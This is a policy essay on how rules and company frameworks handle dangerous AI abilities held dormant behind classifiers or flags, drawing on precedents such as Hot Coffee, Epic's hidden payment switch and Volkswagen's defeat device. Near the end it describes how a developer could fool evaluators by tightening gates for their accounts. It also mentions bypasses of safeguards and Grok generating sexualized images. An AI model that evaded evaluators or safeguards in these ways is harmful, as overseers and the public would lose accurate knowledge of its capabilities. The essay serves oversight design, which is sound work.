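4. **A signed statement about hidden changes.** The developer should list anything that alters prompts, internal activity or weights for some requests, or confirm in writing that nothing does.
5. **Versions and dates** for the weights, classifiers, system prompt and run-time flags. The developer should hold them still during the test or report each change, so that nobody mistakes a new classifier for a weaker model.
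6. **The means to bring out the model's full ability,** including tools, enough computing time and a version without trained refusals. If that version differs from the released model in other ways, the evaluator needs a comparison of the two.
7. **Protection for private questions.** If the developer has to keep records to catch misuse, it could store the evaluator's traffic where its training staff can't read it.
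8. **The right to publish bad results by a fixed date.** ARC Prize publishes within 30 days of a new model's release, and doesn't let sponsors edit or delay its results.
9. **The history of internal use,** with the date when staff first got the model, the permissions it had and any incidents.
10. **Permission for a second team to repeat the main tests** under the same conditions.

A developer may have good reason to refuse some of these requests. Access to the open state is dangerous, as the UK institute's tests showed, and an evaluator with poor security shouldn't have it. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should publish the refusal next to the score and mark the ability as untested, because a low score caused by the gate is less useful than no score.

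## Working out which reviews a switch-on triggers

An evaluator can only ask a developer for access, but a law or a company's own policy can require a review. Each such rule has a trigger, an event that makes a test or report due. A rule can miss a dormant capability if neither installing the capability nor switching it on triggers a review.

Suppose a lab releases a model in January 2027. The model can write working exploits, but a classifier blocks customers who ask for them. The lab's own staff have used the model without the classifier since autumn 2026. In July the lab changes a setting, but not the weights, so that every customer can get exploits from the model. The lab sells the model in California, New York and the European Union. It earns more than $500 million a year and trained the model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it is large enough to be covered by all the main AI laws.

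Most current rules take some account of the function in January, because the model is new, but few clearly require anything in July, when the public gets the exploits.

### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act, which defines deploying as "to make a frontier model available to a third party for use". Engineers call this a release. A lab that runs a model on its servers only for its own staff hasn't deployed it in this sense.

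In January, the lab must therefore produce a report before or at the time of the release. The report must list any general restrictions on use, which should include the block on exploits. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Those assessments follow the lab's own published framework, which must set out how the lab decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A model still has a capability when a classifier blocks access to it, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as deploying it.

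Exploit writing may fall outside that definition for another reason. The act covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who asks for an exploit and then uses it himself is arguably supervising, so the lab could conclude in good faith that its function poses no catastrophic risk as California defines it. The lab could not make that argument if the dormant function were expert help with a biological weapon, because that part of the definition applies with or without human oversight. In either case, the definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

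Whether July counts depends on whether the model has been "substantially modified". The act doesn't define the term and requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. The one hint of what legislators had in mind is in the act's rule for adding up the computing power behind a model, which counts "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Both named examples change the weights. A lab could reasonably read "modified" as meaning a change to the weights and publish nothing in July. It could just as reasonably decide that the model is substantially modified because customers are getting a version that behaves differently in the most dangerous respect.

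One argument for leaving the decision to developers is that an AI company may adjust its classifiers almost as often as a software firm adds toggles, and a public report on each adjustment would make the important ones hard to find. But the act also obliges a large developer to comply with its own framework. This gives developers an incentive to write a vague test, which carries little risk, because a developer that promises to report every significant switch-on can be penalized for missing one.

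The ban on developers making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk could matter too. If the January report describes the block as a safeguard and is still on the lab's website in August, readers will get the wrong impression. It is unclear whether leaving an old report online counts as making a statement.

The act does cover the lab's own use of the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could thus learn about the unrestricted version months before July, but the public would not, since these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The duty covers "any" assessment, so a lab that hasn't assessed a function has nothing to send about it, although its framework must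 still describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use.

### New York

New York adopted nearly the same wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and the negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, early enough to cover the invented case.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, treats "deploy" and "substantially modified" as California does. The January release requires a report, and the lab's framework determines whether the July switch-on does. An earlier version of the bill defined "deploy" more broadly, starting with "to use a frontier model". Under that definition, the lab would have deployed the model in the autumn, when its staff began using it with the exploits available.

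New York differs from California mostly in supervision. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs approval from New York's new AI office, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it whenever the information in it changes materially. The act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which would record a switch-on. The office can require other information too, so it might be able to add a list of dormant functions, but the act doesn't oblige it to.

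### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. That wording doesn't require the weights to have changed. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details and is a voluntary way to meet the obligation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model started on August 2, 2026.

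A lab that follows the Code has to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. The exploit writing therefore counts in January, even though no customer can use it. The lab must also leave a safety margin for the possibility that its safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and it deactivates one itself when it switches on the exploit writing in July.

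The Code is also the clearest of the AI rules about July, because the January report has to list foreseeable conditions under which the lab's justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If the lab has argued that the risk is acceptable because a classifier blocks exploits, removing the block is an obvious condition to list. The Code's examples of reasons to update the report include a listed condition coming true and a material change in the model's abilities or in what it has the means to do, for instance through "access to additional tools", which requires no change to the model's weights.

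Samwald and colleagues also list staged access among the possible safeguards, such as "limiting API access to vetted users" (an API is the connection through which outside programs call the model). If restricting access helps make the risk acceptable, lifting the restriction removes part of the justification for accepting that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, includes changes in user access among those that can prompt a developer to run lighter evaluations between the full ones.

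It is less clear whether the lab must finish the new assessment before the July release. If "a deliberate change to a model" triggers the update and the lab puts that change on the market, the lab has to finish the assessment and report first. For other triggers, it need only update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". The lab could argue that its classifier is separate software, so switching it off changes the system around the model and not the model. The Code's introduction gives this argument some support because it limits the chapter to models and excludes AI systems. But the same passage says developers should consider the surrounding software when they assess risk, and another says they should read the whole chapter in light of its purpose. A regulator would probably expect the assessment before the release.

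The developer of one of the most capable models on the market must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which limits how long a change can go unreported. In the invented case, that update is due in July anyway. If the lab had made the change in February and treated it as outside the model, the AI Office might not have seen a full account until then. The lab can skip a regular update if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of action haven't changed, but that would be hard to claim after a switch-on of this kind.

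Since toggles can select users by country, the lab can also avoid the EU deadline by leaving the function off in the EU. It could turn on exploit writing in the United States in July and in Europe in October, after finishing the assessment. This would meet the Code's requirement for the European market, though an attacker in another country could still use the exploits against a company in Europe.

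### The executive order and its unpublished framework

The US government also has a review, under an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether "model(s) under development" qualify as "covered frontier models" and can give the government access to those that do for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them.

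The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. That test should cover the exploit writing before January if testers run the model without its classifier, but the order doesn't specify whether they should. The order also limits the test to cyber capabilities, so a model with a dormant ability in biology could fall below the threshold no matter how dangerous that ability was.

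By July the model is no longer under development, and its trusted partners may have had it for seven months. The order doesn't provide for a second review when a developer switches on more of a released model. Officials may have added one to the framework, which they finalized in August 2026 but didn't publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or who has access to the document.

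The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the text, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

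The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper a developer could ignore all this. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The June suspension of Fable 5 supports that view, and the Brennan Center (2026) suggested at the time that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Fable 5 was already public when it was suspended, so a lab can't assume that officials will lose interest in a model after release. A cautious lab would tell them about the July switch-on in advance, even though it wouldn't know whether any rule required it.

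### A law that counts functions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a trigger that fits a switch-on much better. The trigger applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks of their services every year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The article concerns what a service does for its users, so it makes no difference whether a new function comes from new weights, new code or switching on an existing flag.

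Article 34 doesn't define "deploying". Engineers would say the lab deploys its exploit-writing function in January, when it installs the model. But a function can hardly have a critical impact on users who can't reach it, so July is more likely the deployment date. The words "likely" and "critical" are also open to dispute, and the company is the first to judge whether they apply.

The Commission enforced this duty against TikTok in 2024. That April TikTok launched a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain, with a program that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the program could be addictive, particularly for children, and asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before the launch. TikTok didn't produce one by the deadline. On April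 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the program, and two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily. TikTok also promised to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to replace it with anything similar, and in August the Commission made this promise binding.

The function was off within two days of the case opening, and the binding promise came after 105 days, which is fast for a regulator. Because TikTok settled, the Commission never had to prove that the rewards were likely to have a critical impact, so other companies still don't know where that threshold lies.

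The Grok case is closer to a switched-on AI capability. Around the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, and it produced large numbers of sexualized images, some of children. Grok had long been part of X by then. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions. One question was whether X had sent the Commission a risk report on those functions before deploying them. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

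Opening an investigation doesn't establish that X broke the law, and the DSA sets no deadline for a decision. The Commission could still ask about a new function in an old service without first showing that xAI had built a new or substantially modified model, whereas an official applying SB 53 would have to start with that question.

The DSA wouldn't necessarily require a review before the lab switches on exploit writing. Article 34 applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, and a lab that sells its model mainly to businesses and software developers may not run one. The lab could then release a dangerous capability to thousands of programmers without facing a duty that would have applied to a points program on a video app.

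### What the companies promise

Company policies matter more than they used to, because California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering the July switch-on. It applies to new frontier models and to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as letting customers fine-tune a model or adding significant new features. This clause doesn't require a change to the weights, but it applies only if the new conditions make the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. A safeguards report that relied on a classifier would surely stop applying once the classifier let exploits through. But OpenAI decides whether a change qualifies, and a smaller one, such as moving the boundary for one kind of request,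 might not. OpenAI's reviews between stages might not apply either, because the model stays in the same stage.

Anthropic organized its policy differently when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds a discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. Anthropic tests its models with safeguards off, so the exploit writing would already count toward the model's capability in January. Switching it on in July would not make the model more capable, so the change could wait for the next regular report. Anthropic made a broadly similar change in August 2026, when it opened everyday biology to Fable 5's users. It announced that change publicly, but a periodic report is a weak check if the company can make such a change first and describe it months later.

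The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Whether the July case requires another assessment depends on what "capabilities" means. The model has gained a meaningful new capability from the customers' point of view, but not from that of the engineers who tested it without the classifier in January.

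All three companies will therefore probably examine the dormant function before the first release. But the more thoroughly a lab tested the function in January, the more easily it can argue in July that it has nothing left to assess. The January tests may well have measured the model's ability accurately, but they couldn't show what happens when millions of people use it without a block, or how many organizations have installed the relevant repairs by July.

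### "Experimental" models and late system cards

A company can also delay a review by choosing what it calls a release. Two disputes from 2025 show how this worked before the state laws took effect.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and described it as experimental. Paying subscribers could use it at once and users of the free app within days. Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April, and the first version was brief. The company said that it uses experimental releases to gather feedback before general availability, when it would publish the documentation. Critics replied that a model open to the public has been released, even if it is labeled experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before,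 but Google said it was keeping them.

OpenAI had left a similar gap a few weeks earlier. On February 2, 2025, it launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers paying $200 a month. Those customers could not read the system card until 23 days later, when OpenAI published it and extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions. The card rated the model medium risk in several areas, including cybersecurity, but those ratings would not have justified withholding the tool under OpenAI's rules.

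Both companies tied the documents to a later stage of the rollout. If the documents come only at the last stage, outsiders lose most of the benefit of staged access.

SB 53 largely closes this gap for new models, because the report is due when any third party first gets the model for use. The act makes an exception for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company might argue that an experimental release qualifies because the company wants feedback. The exception plainly covers a few dozen hired testers. It would be hard to apply it to subscribers paying $200 a month for finished reports, though no court has decided where the exception ends. The act helps much less with the July switch-on, because the lab has already published its report and may never owe another for that model.

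### The case under each rule

| Rule | What triggers it | Does the dormant function count in January? | Does the switch-on count in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, public report | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Yes, if it could pose a catastrophic risk. **Unclear** for exploits that a person asks for and uses | **Unclear.** The developer's own framework decides |
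| The same laws, reports on internal use | Every three months, or another schedule | Yes, if the lab has assessed the risk of its staff's use | Not as such, because these reports don't cover customers' use |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market; a material change to the justification; every six months | Yes, "with the model fully elicited" | Yes. **Unclear** whether the assessment must come first |
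| US executive order | Planned release of a covered model to trusted partners | Yes, if testers measure it with the gate open. Cyber capabilities only | Not in the order. **Unclear** in the unpublished framework |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "Deploying functionalities" likely to have a critical impact | Probably not | Yes, if the impact is critical and the service is a very large platform or search engine |
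| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A new frontier model; a significant change in deployment conditions | Yes | Probably, if the old reports no longer apply |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Every three to six months; a significantly more capable model | Yes | In the next regular report |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | First release; meaningful new capabilities | Yes | **Unclear** what counts as a new capability |

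Whether a switch-on triggers a review can depend more on how the lab does it than on how dangerous the capability is. If the lab had opened the gate by fine-tuning the model for an afternoon, it would have changed the weights, and "substantially modified" would be easier to apply. If it got the same result by changing a classifier setting, the change might go unreported. This gives companies an incentive to build gates outside the weights. The incentive isn't all bad for safety, because those gates are also the fastest to close again.

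The pace of a switch-on can also affect which reviews it triggers. Suppose the lab lets another sixth of its customers write exploits each month from February to July. It could treat each step as too minor to be a substantial modification, a significant change in deployment conditions or a critical impact. The Code's six-monthly report should cover the combined change, provided the lab compares July with January rather than with June. Neither California nor New York has a regular public report on a released model that would cover it.

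## Writing a rule for switched-off capabilities

Most AI rules call for a review when a developer releases a new model, so they can miss a dormant capability being switched on in an old one. Makers of video games, phone apps, aircraft and cars have also sold products with built-in functions switched off. Their regulators and reviewers have had years to work out what to require, and some of their requirements would suit AI.

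### Hot Coffee

In September 2004 the publisher Take-Two and its studio Rockstar Games applied for an age rating for Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the US games industry's ratings body, works from a questionnaire and video footage that the publisher supplies. The companies didn't tell the board that the disc held an interactive sex scene, which players couldn't reach in normal play. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) notes that the board's published rules didn't require them to disclose it. The Register (2005) explains that those rules covered hidden material that players were meant to unlock, for example with a code.

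The board rated the game Mature, for ages 17 and up. The PC version came out on June 7, 2005, and two days later enthusiasts posted a small program called "Hot Coffee" that turned the scene on. On July 20 the ESRB (2005) revoked the rating and changed it to Adults Only for existing copies, although Rockstar said it had never meant anyone to see the scene. Most retailers refused to sell the game with that rating. Take-Two and Rockstar later settled Federal Trade Commission charges that they had failed to disclose important information about the game's content, according to InternetNews' *‘Grand Theft Auto,’ FTC Settle Over Secrets*.

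Since then, publishers have had to disclose or remove any "pertinent content" on the disc, meaning content that could affect the rating. Game Developer's *ESRB Demands Publisher Audit For Hidden Game Content* quotes an email in which the board told publishers that a scene still counts if the code skips it. The board also asked them to check every game launched since September 1, 2004 and report any problems by January 9, 2006. A publisher that didn't report such content could face penalties if somebody later unlocked it, with or without the publisher's permission.

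The board rates a locked scene as if players could already play it, so it doesn't have to predict whether they will find the scene.

### Fortnite's hidden payment system

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* are stricter and forbid "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" in iPhone apps. Developers must describe each new function specifically, give Apple's reviewers access to it and keep the servers behind it running during the review. If a developer breaks the rule, Apple can remove its app and close its account.

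Epic Games deliberately broke this rule in 2020 to avoid Apple's 30 percent commission on purchases in its game Fortnite. *Epic v. Apple* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Fortnite regularly checked Epic's server, which could make it show functions already in its code, much like a run-time flag. In May 2020, Epic planned internally to submit a version containing a dormant payment option and "flip the switch" once it could go about three weeks without updating the game. Epic's security team attacked the code beforehand to make sure Apple couldn't work out what it was for.

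Epic submitted the new version on August 3, and Apple approved it. Early on August 13, Epic's server sent the signal that let players pay Epic directly. Apple removed Fortnite from its store later that morning. A reviewer who had tried every button in the approved version would have found nothing wrong, because the function depended on a server Epic controlled.

Removing the game from the store apparently didn't disable the payment option in copies people had already installed. Epic collected $12,167,719 through it between August and October. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) ordered Epic to pay Apple 30 percent of that, or about $3.65 million, plus the same share of later revenue. The prospect of punishment hadn't deterred Epic. One of its founders had predicted a better than even chance that Apple and Google would remove the game immediately, and Epic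 had a lawsuit ready to file the same day.

### Deactivated code in aircraft

Aviation allows dormant functions if the manufacturer plans for them openly. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, distinguishes deactivated code, which is included on purpose and traces to a written requirement, from dead code, which is left in by mistake. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that dead code cannot be justified under the standard. People often confuse the two, so the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's engineers to check that manufacturers have used the terms correctly.

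*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to changes in the standard, sets out what a manufacturer must do about deactivated code:

1. Identify it in the plans for the project, including the plan that goes to the certification authority.
2. Design and build a mechanism that prevents anyone from activating it by accident.
3. Develop it in the same way as the rest of the software. The manufacturer can do less checking if the code isn't meant to run in any configuration.

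The earlier version of the standard already required the manufacturer to describe how it would keep the code off. As the guide points out, that version didn't tell engineers to design for keeping it off, so they could leave the problem until late in the project.

Two other provisions would be useful for AI. Manufacturers can sometimes cite years of trouble-free service as evidence that software is safe, but they have to account for any code that was deactivated during those years, because a function that never ran has no safety record. The standard also lets the manufacturer and the authority agree in advance on limits within which an airline may modify certain software without further review by the authority.

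NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* addresses a similar problem for spacecraft. It calls for project teams to compare the risk of leaving unused code in with the risk of removing it, and to present the analysis at design reviews. Removing code isn't always safer, because it changes a program that has already been tested.

### Hidden settings in cars

Carmakers sometimes have good reason to weaken a car's emission controls temporarily, for example to protect a cold engine. US rules call the parts and software that adjust these controls auxiliary emission control devices. The 2011 version of EPA's *Information requirements* requires manufacturers to list every such device, what it senses and controls, and why it is there. If a device makes the controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify it in detail and explain why it isn't an illegal "defeat device". When the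 manufacturer changes a model already in production, it must notify the EPA by the time the change takes effect and describe how it affects emissions.

Such a list depends on the company's honesty, as the Volkswagen case showed. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 diesel cars, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The duty to list devices didn't reveal this. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, regulators investigated after researchers at West Virginia University and a nonprofit group raised questions about the cars' emissions. In September 2015, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its own checks.

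US regulators learned about a hidden Tesla setting in a similar way. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, regularly prompts drivers to put pressure on the steering wheel to show they are paying attention. In June 2023, an anonymous hacker found a setting that removed most or all of these prompts (Fortune, 2023). The press called it "Elon Mode", a name the hacker had given it (Electrek, 2023). He could turn it on because he had full control of the car's computer.

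On July 26 the road-safety regulator NHTSA (2023) sent Tesla an order with ten requests as part of an open investigation of Autopilot. It asked how many cars had the setting installed and how many had it switched on. It also asked how to activate the setting and reverse it, why Tesla had put it in customers' cars, whether the company planned to enable it within a year, and what tests and crashes there had been. An officer of the company had to sign the answers under oath, and late or incomplete answers could bring fines of up to $26,315 a day.

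A regulator would want answers to these questions before customers get the cars, but the order doesn't cite any duty on Tesla to report the setting in advance.

### The precedents side by side

| | What the company must list | What gets tested | Who is told | What activation triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, since 2005 | Any content on the disc that could affect the rating | The board rates locked content as if it were playable | The ratings board | Possible penalties if the content was undisclosed |
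| iPhone apps | Every new function, and none may be dormant | Reviewers can use each function, with its servers running | Apple | Possible removal of the app and the developer's account |
| Aircraft software | Deactivated code and what keeps it off | The code, like any other, with lighter checks if it should never run | The certification authority | No new review for user changes within agreed limits |
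| Car emissions | Every device that adjusts the controls, with reasons | Emissions and, since 2015, signs of a defeat device | The EPA | Notice by the time a production change takes effect |
| Tesla's setting | Nothing in advance, then answers to ten requests | Whatever Tesla chose to test | NHTSA, after the press | Nothing automatic |

### A rule in four parts

A rule for dangerous AI capabilities could take something from each of these:

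1. **Inventory.** The developer lists each dangerous ability that is switched off for some users, who already has it, and what keeps it from everybody else.
2. **Testing in the on state.** The developer and at least one outside team measure the ability with the gate open before the model goes into service.
3. **Protection against activation.** The developer explains how it prevents its own staff from turning the ability on by mistake, and how it keeps outsiders from getting at it.
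4. **Notice when switched on.** The developer notifies the regulator before it gives the ability to a new group, and immediately if it learns that outsiders have unlocked it.

The EPA accepts notice from carmakers on the day of a change. For an ability such as exploit writing, notice should come earlier, because a working exploit can't be recalled the way a car that pollutes too much can.

The fourth part needs a clearer trigger than the "substantially modified" model in California's and New York's laws. A change in who can do what would serve better. The developer keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an ability and a group of users who can use it, and compares today's list with the one at the last full review:

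```
for each (ability, group) in planned access:
    if ability is below the severity threshold:    no review
    else if (ability, group) was not in the last review:

review first
    else if group exceeds its agreed size:         review first
    else:                                          no review
```

In the invented case of the lab that releases a model in January and lets everyone write exploits with it in July, the January list would pair exploit writing with the lab's staff. In July the lab would need a review before adding the pair "exploit writing, all customers", whether it retrained the model or changed a classifier setting. Admitting a sixth of its customers each month wouldn't avoid the review, because the comparison is always with the last review and the first month's customers would already be a new group.

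The rule would treat publishing a model's weights as giving its suppressed abilities to everyone who can retrain it. Video games offer a close precedent, since Rockstar locked a scene but left it on a disc it could no longer control. Under this rule, Meta would have had to test its Chameleon model with image generation switched on before publishing it, an ability that outside researchers unlocked within about a month.

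Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 and its successors show where this trigger would be easy to apply and where it wouldn't:

| Change in 2026 | New access? | Review under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| July: a stricter cyber classifier | No | None |
| August: everyday biology for the public | Yes | None, if tests confirm that dangerous questions stay blocked |
| September: the public can look for vulnerabilities in source code | Yes | Depends on the threshold, since another public model already allowed this |
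| October: security firms at large can apply for exploit development | Yes, for a new group | Yes, before the program opens |

The review in October might have delayed honest security firms by several weeks. Agreed limits, as in aviation, would reduce such delays later. If the regulator had approved the vetting process for up to 500 firms, Anthropic could have admitted the next 499 without asking again.

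### Weights have no parts list

An aircraft manufacturer can list its deactivated code because engineers wrote that code to meet a requirement. Nobody can make a complete list of the dormant abilities in a model's weights, so a developer required to certify one could never do so honestly. Aviation's standards would also rule out any ability that appeared unplanned, because it traces back to no requirement.

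The developer can, however, make a complete list of its gates. Classifiers, tool toggles, system prompts and lists of exempt accounts are ordinary software, and somebody at the company wrote each of them. The emissions rules similarly require a carmaker, on request, to list every part that somebody could physically adjust in a way that may affect emissions, even if it is hard to reach. An AI company's equivalent list would include every setting that could let some group of users past a safeguard.

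Developers have to identify the switched-off abilities by measurement. A developer could run the same broad set of tests with the gates open and closed, then list every subject where the scores differ by more than a set amount. In a hypothetical case, a model might score 80 percent on exploit writing with the gates open and 5 percent with them closed, but 71 and 70 percent on tax law. Only exploit writing would go on the list. This method can find a dormant ability that nobody had thought to name, as long as some test involves it.

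An ability that no test covers will stay off the list. The rule shouldn't punish a developer for omitting an ability nobody knew about, but if it punishes only omissions of known abilities, the developer's safest course is not to look for others. Requiring a minimum set of tests would remove most of that incentive. The developer should also have to update the list within a fixed time, perhaps 15 working days, after anyone finds a new ability. When the rule takes effect, the developer could also check its older models, as the ESRB asked publishers to do with their games.

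### Hundreds of trivial flags

A single product such as Claude Code can have hundreds of flags. If each one needed a filing, reviewers would soon stop reading them.

Apple's experience suggests that a ban with no stated threshold makes disputes likely. Read literally, its rule covers any dormant function, however harmless. Epic had used hundreds of ordinary hotfixes since 2018 to turn on new content and fix settings in Fortnite, and the court treated the payment option as different in kind because it secretly enabled "substantive features" in breach of Epic's contract. In practice there was a threshold, but developers had to guess where it was. In *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a programmer asks whether ordinary feature flags break the rule. In another post, *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for “Hidden Features”*,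 a developer complains that Apple found hidden features in an alarm clock app that had none, though this is only the developer's side of the story.

The ESRB's "pertinent content" standard works better because it is tied to a decision: a locked scene matters if it could change the rating. For AI, a flag could count if switching it on would let some group do something that the developer's own safety framework treats as dangerous and that the group couldn't already do nearly as well with other public tools. Kairos, the unreleased background agent in Claude Code, might not meet that test. If so, the rule would miss a function that deserves some outside scrutiny, which is a drawback of using a threshold.

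The developer might sort the flags in its own favor. A regulator could check by inspecting a random sample of the unlisted flags. Suppose there are 490 and inspectors examine 49. If the developer has wrongly left out one dangerous flag, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If it has left out five, they have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would therefore eventually catch a developer that habitually underreports, but they would probably miss a single well-hidden switch.

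A developer might also try to shorten its list by combining several dangerous functions under one flag. The current US rule for heavy-duty engines, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), prevents the equivalent practice because it requires manufacturers to count devices separately if they activate differently. An AI company should likewise list exploit writing for vetted firms and exploit writing for the public as two entries, even if one setting controls both.

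### What disclosure gives away

Attackers could use a public list of dormant capabilities to decide which gates are worth breaking. In its letter about Tesla, NHTSA worried that more drivers might try to activate the setting now that they knew about it. Rivals would also learn what a company was about to release.

Secrecy is weak protection, though, when people have their own copy of the product. Players unlocked Hot Coffee two days after the PC version came out, without help from any filing. A model on a company's own servers is harder to search, so secrecy helps more there. But Anthropic already tells the public that Fable 5 can write exploits and that a gate blocks them. Attackers would gain far more from details of how the gate works, such as a classifier's threshold or the wording of a successful bypass.

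An AI developer can give the regulator those details in confidence by marking them confidential, as carmakers do in their filings to the EPA. Even a confidential filing should leave out working exploits and complete bypasses, because they would make the regulator's files a tempting target. Inspectors who need to see them could view them on the developer's premises.

A drawback of confidentiality is that it keeps information from the public, as the Tesla case shows. Tesla replied on August 25, 2023, the day its answer was due, and asked for the whole reply to be treated as confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023) records that no public version was available as a result. Drivers who shared the road with these cars couldn't find out from the reply how many had the setting switched on.

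A rule for AI should therefore set a minimum that the developer must disclose. It could cover the general kind of ability, which groups have it, when each group got it, who tested it while it was switched on, and whether the regulator has reviewed it. An entry might read "Exploit writing: staff since October 2026, 40 vetted firms since January 2027, off for the public, tested by two outside teams". This would reveal a little to competitors and almost nothing to attackers.

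The choice of reviewer also matters. Apple would have lost its 30 percent commission on every sale that moved to Epic's payment system, so even a fully open request had little chance. Epic did ask for permission to offer its own payments in June 2020, and Apple refused. An AI developer would have good reason to withhold information if its filings went to a company that sells a competing model or to an agency that might buy the capability.

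### Developers who hide a switch

Volkswagen and Epic both got past reviewers who were examining the right product, because the companies controlled what the reviewers saw. A dishonest AI developer could do the same by making its gate stricter for accounts it recognizes as belonging to evaluators.

The car industry's rules offer two remedies. One is to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under the US rule reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, if the EPA suspects a design, the manufacturer must show that the design doesn't weaken emission controls unnecessarily. An AI developer could similarly have to prove that a suspicious setting isn't a way around review, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider who can't see its servers. The other remedy is to test the product as customers get it. Researchers with no role in certification raised the alarm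 about Volkswagen, and evaluators who buy ordinary accounts unannounced could similarly detect a gate that behaves differently under test.

Penalties help only if they exceed what the company hopes to gain. Epic's $3.65 million was a share of money it had already collected, and it was seeking a change in Apple's rules that it expected to be worth far more. Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty on top of civil settlements.

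None of this would reliably expose an ability that is off in every account an outsider can buy. Apple's reviewers were in that position with Fortnite for ten days. To find one, a regulator would need the right to inspect the live settings on the developer's servers, or an employee who knows about the switch and can report it safely. Epic's plan involved engineers, security staff, executives and a public relations firm, so many people could have told Apple.
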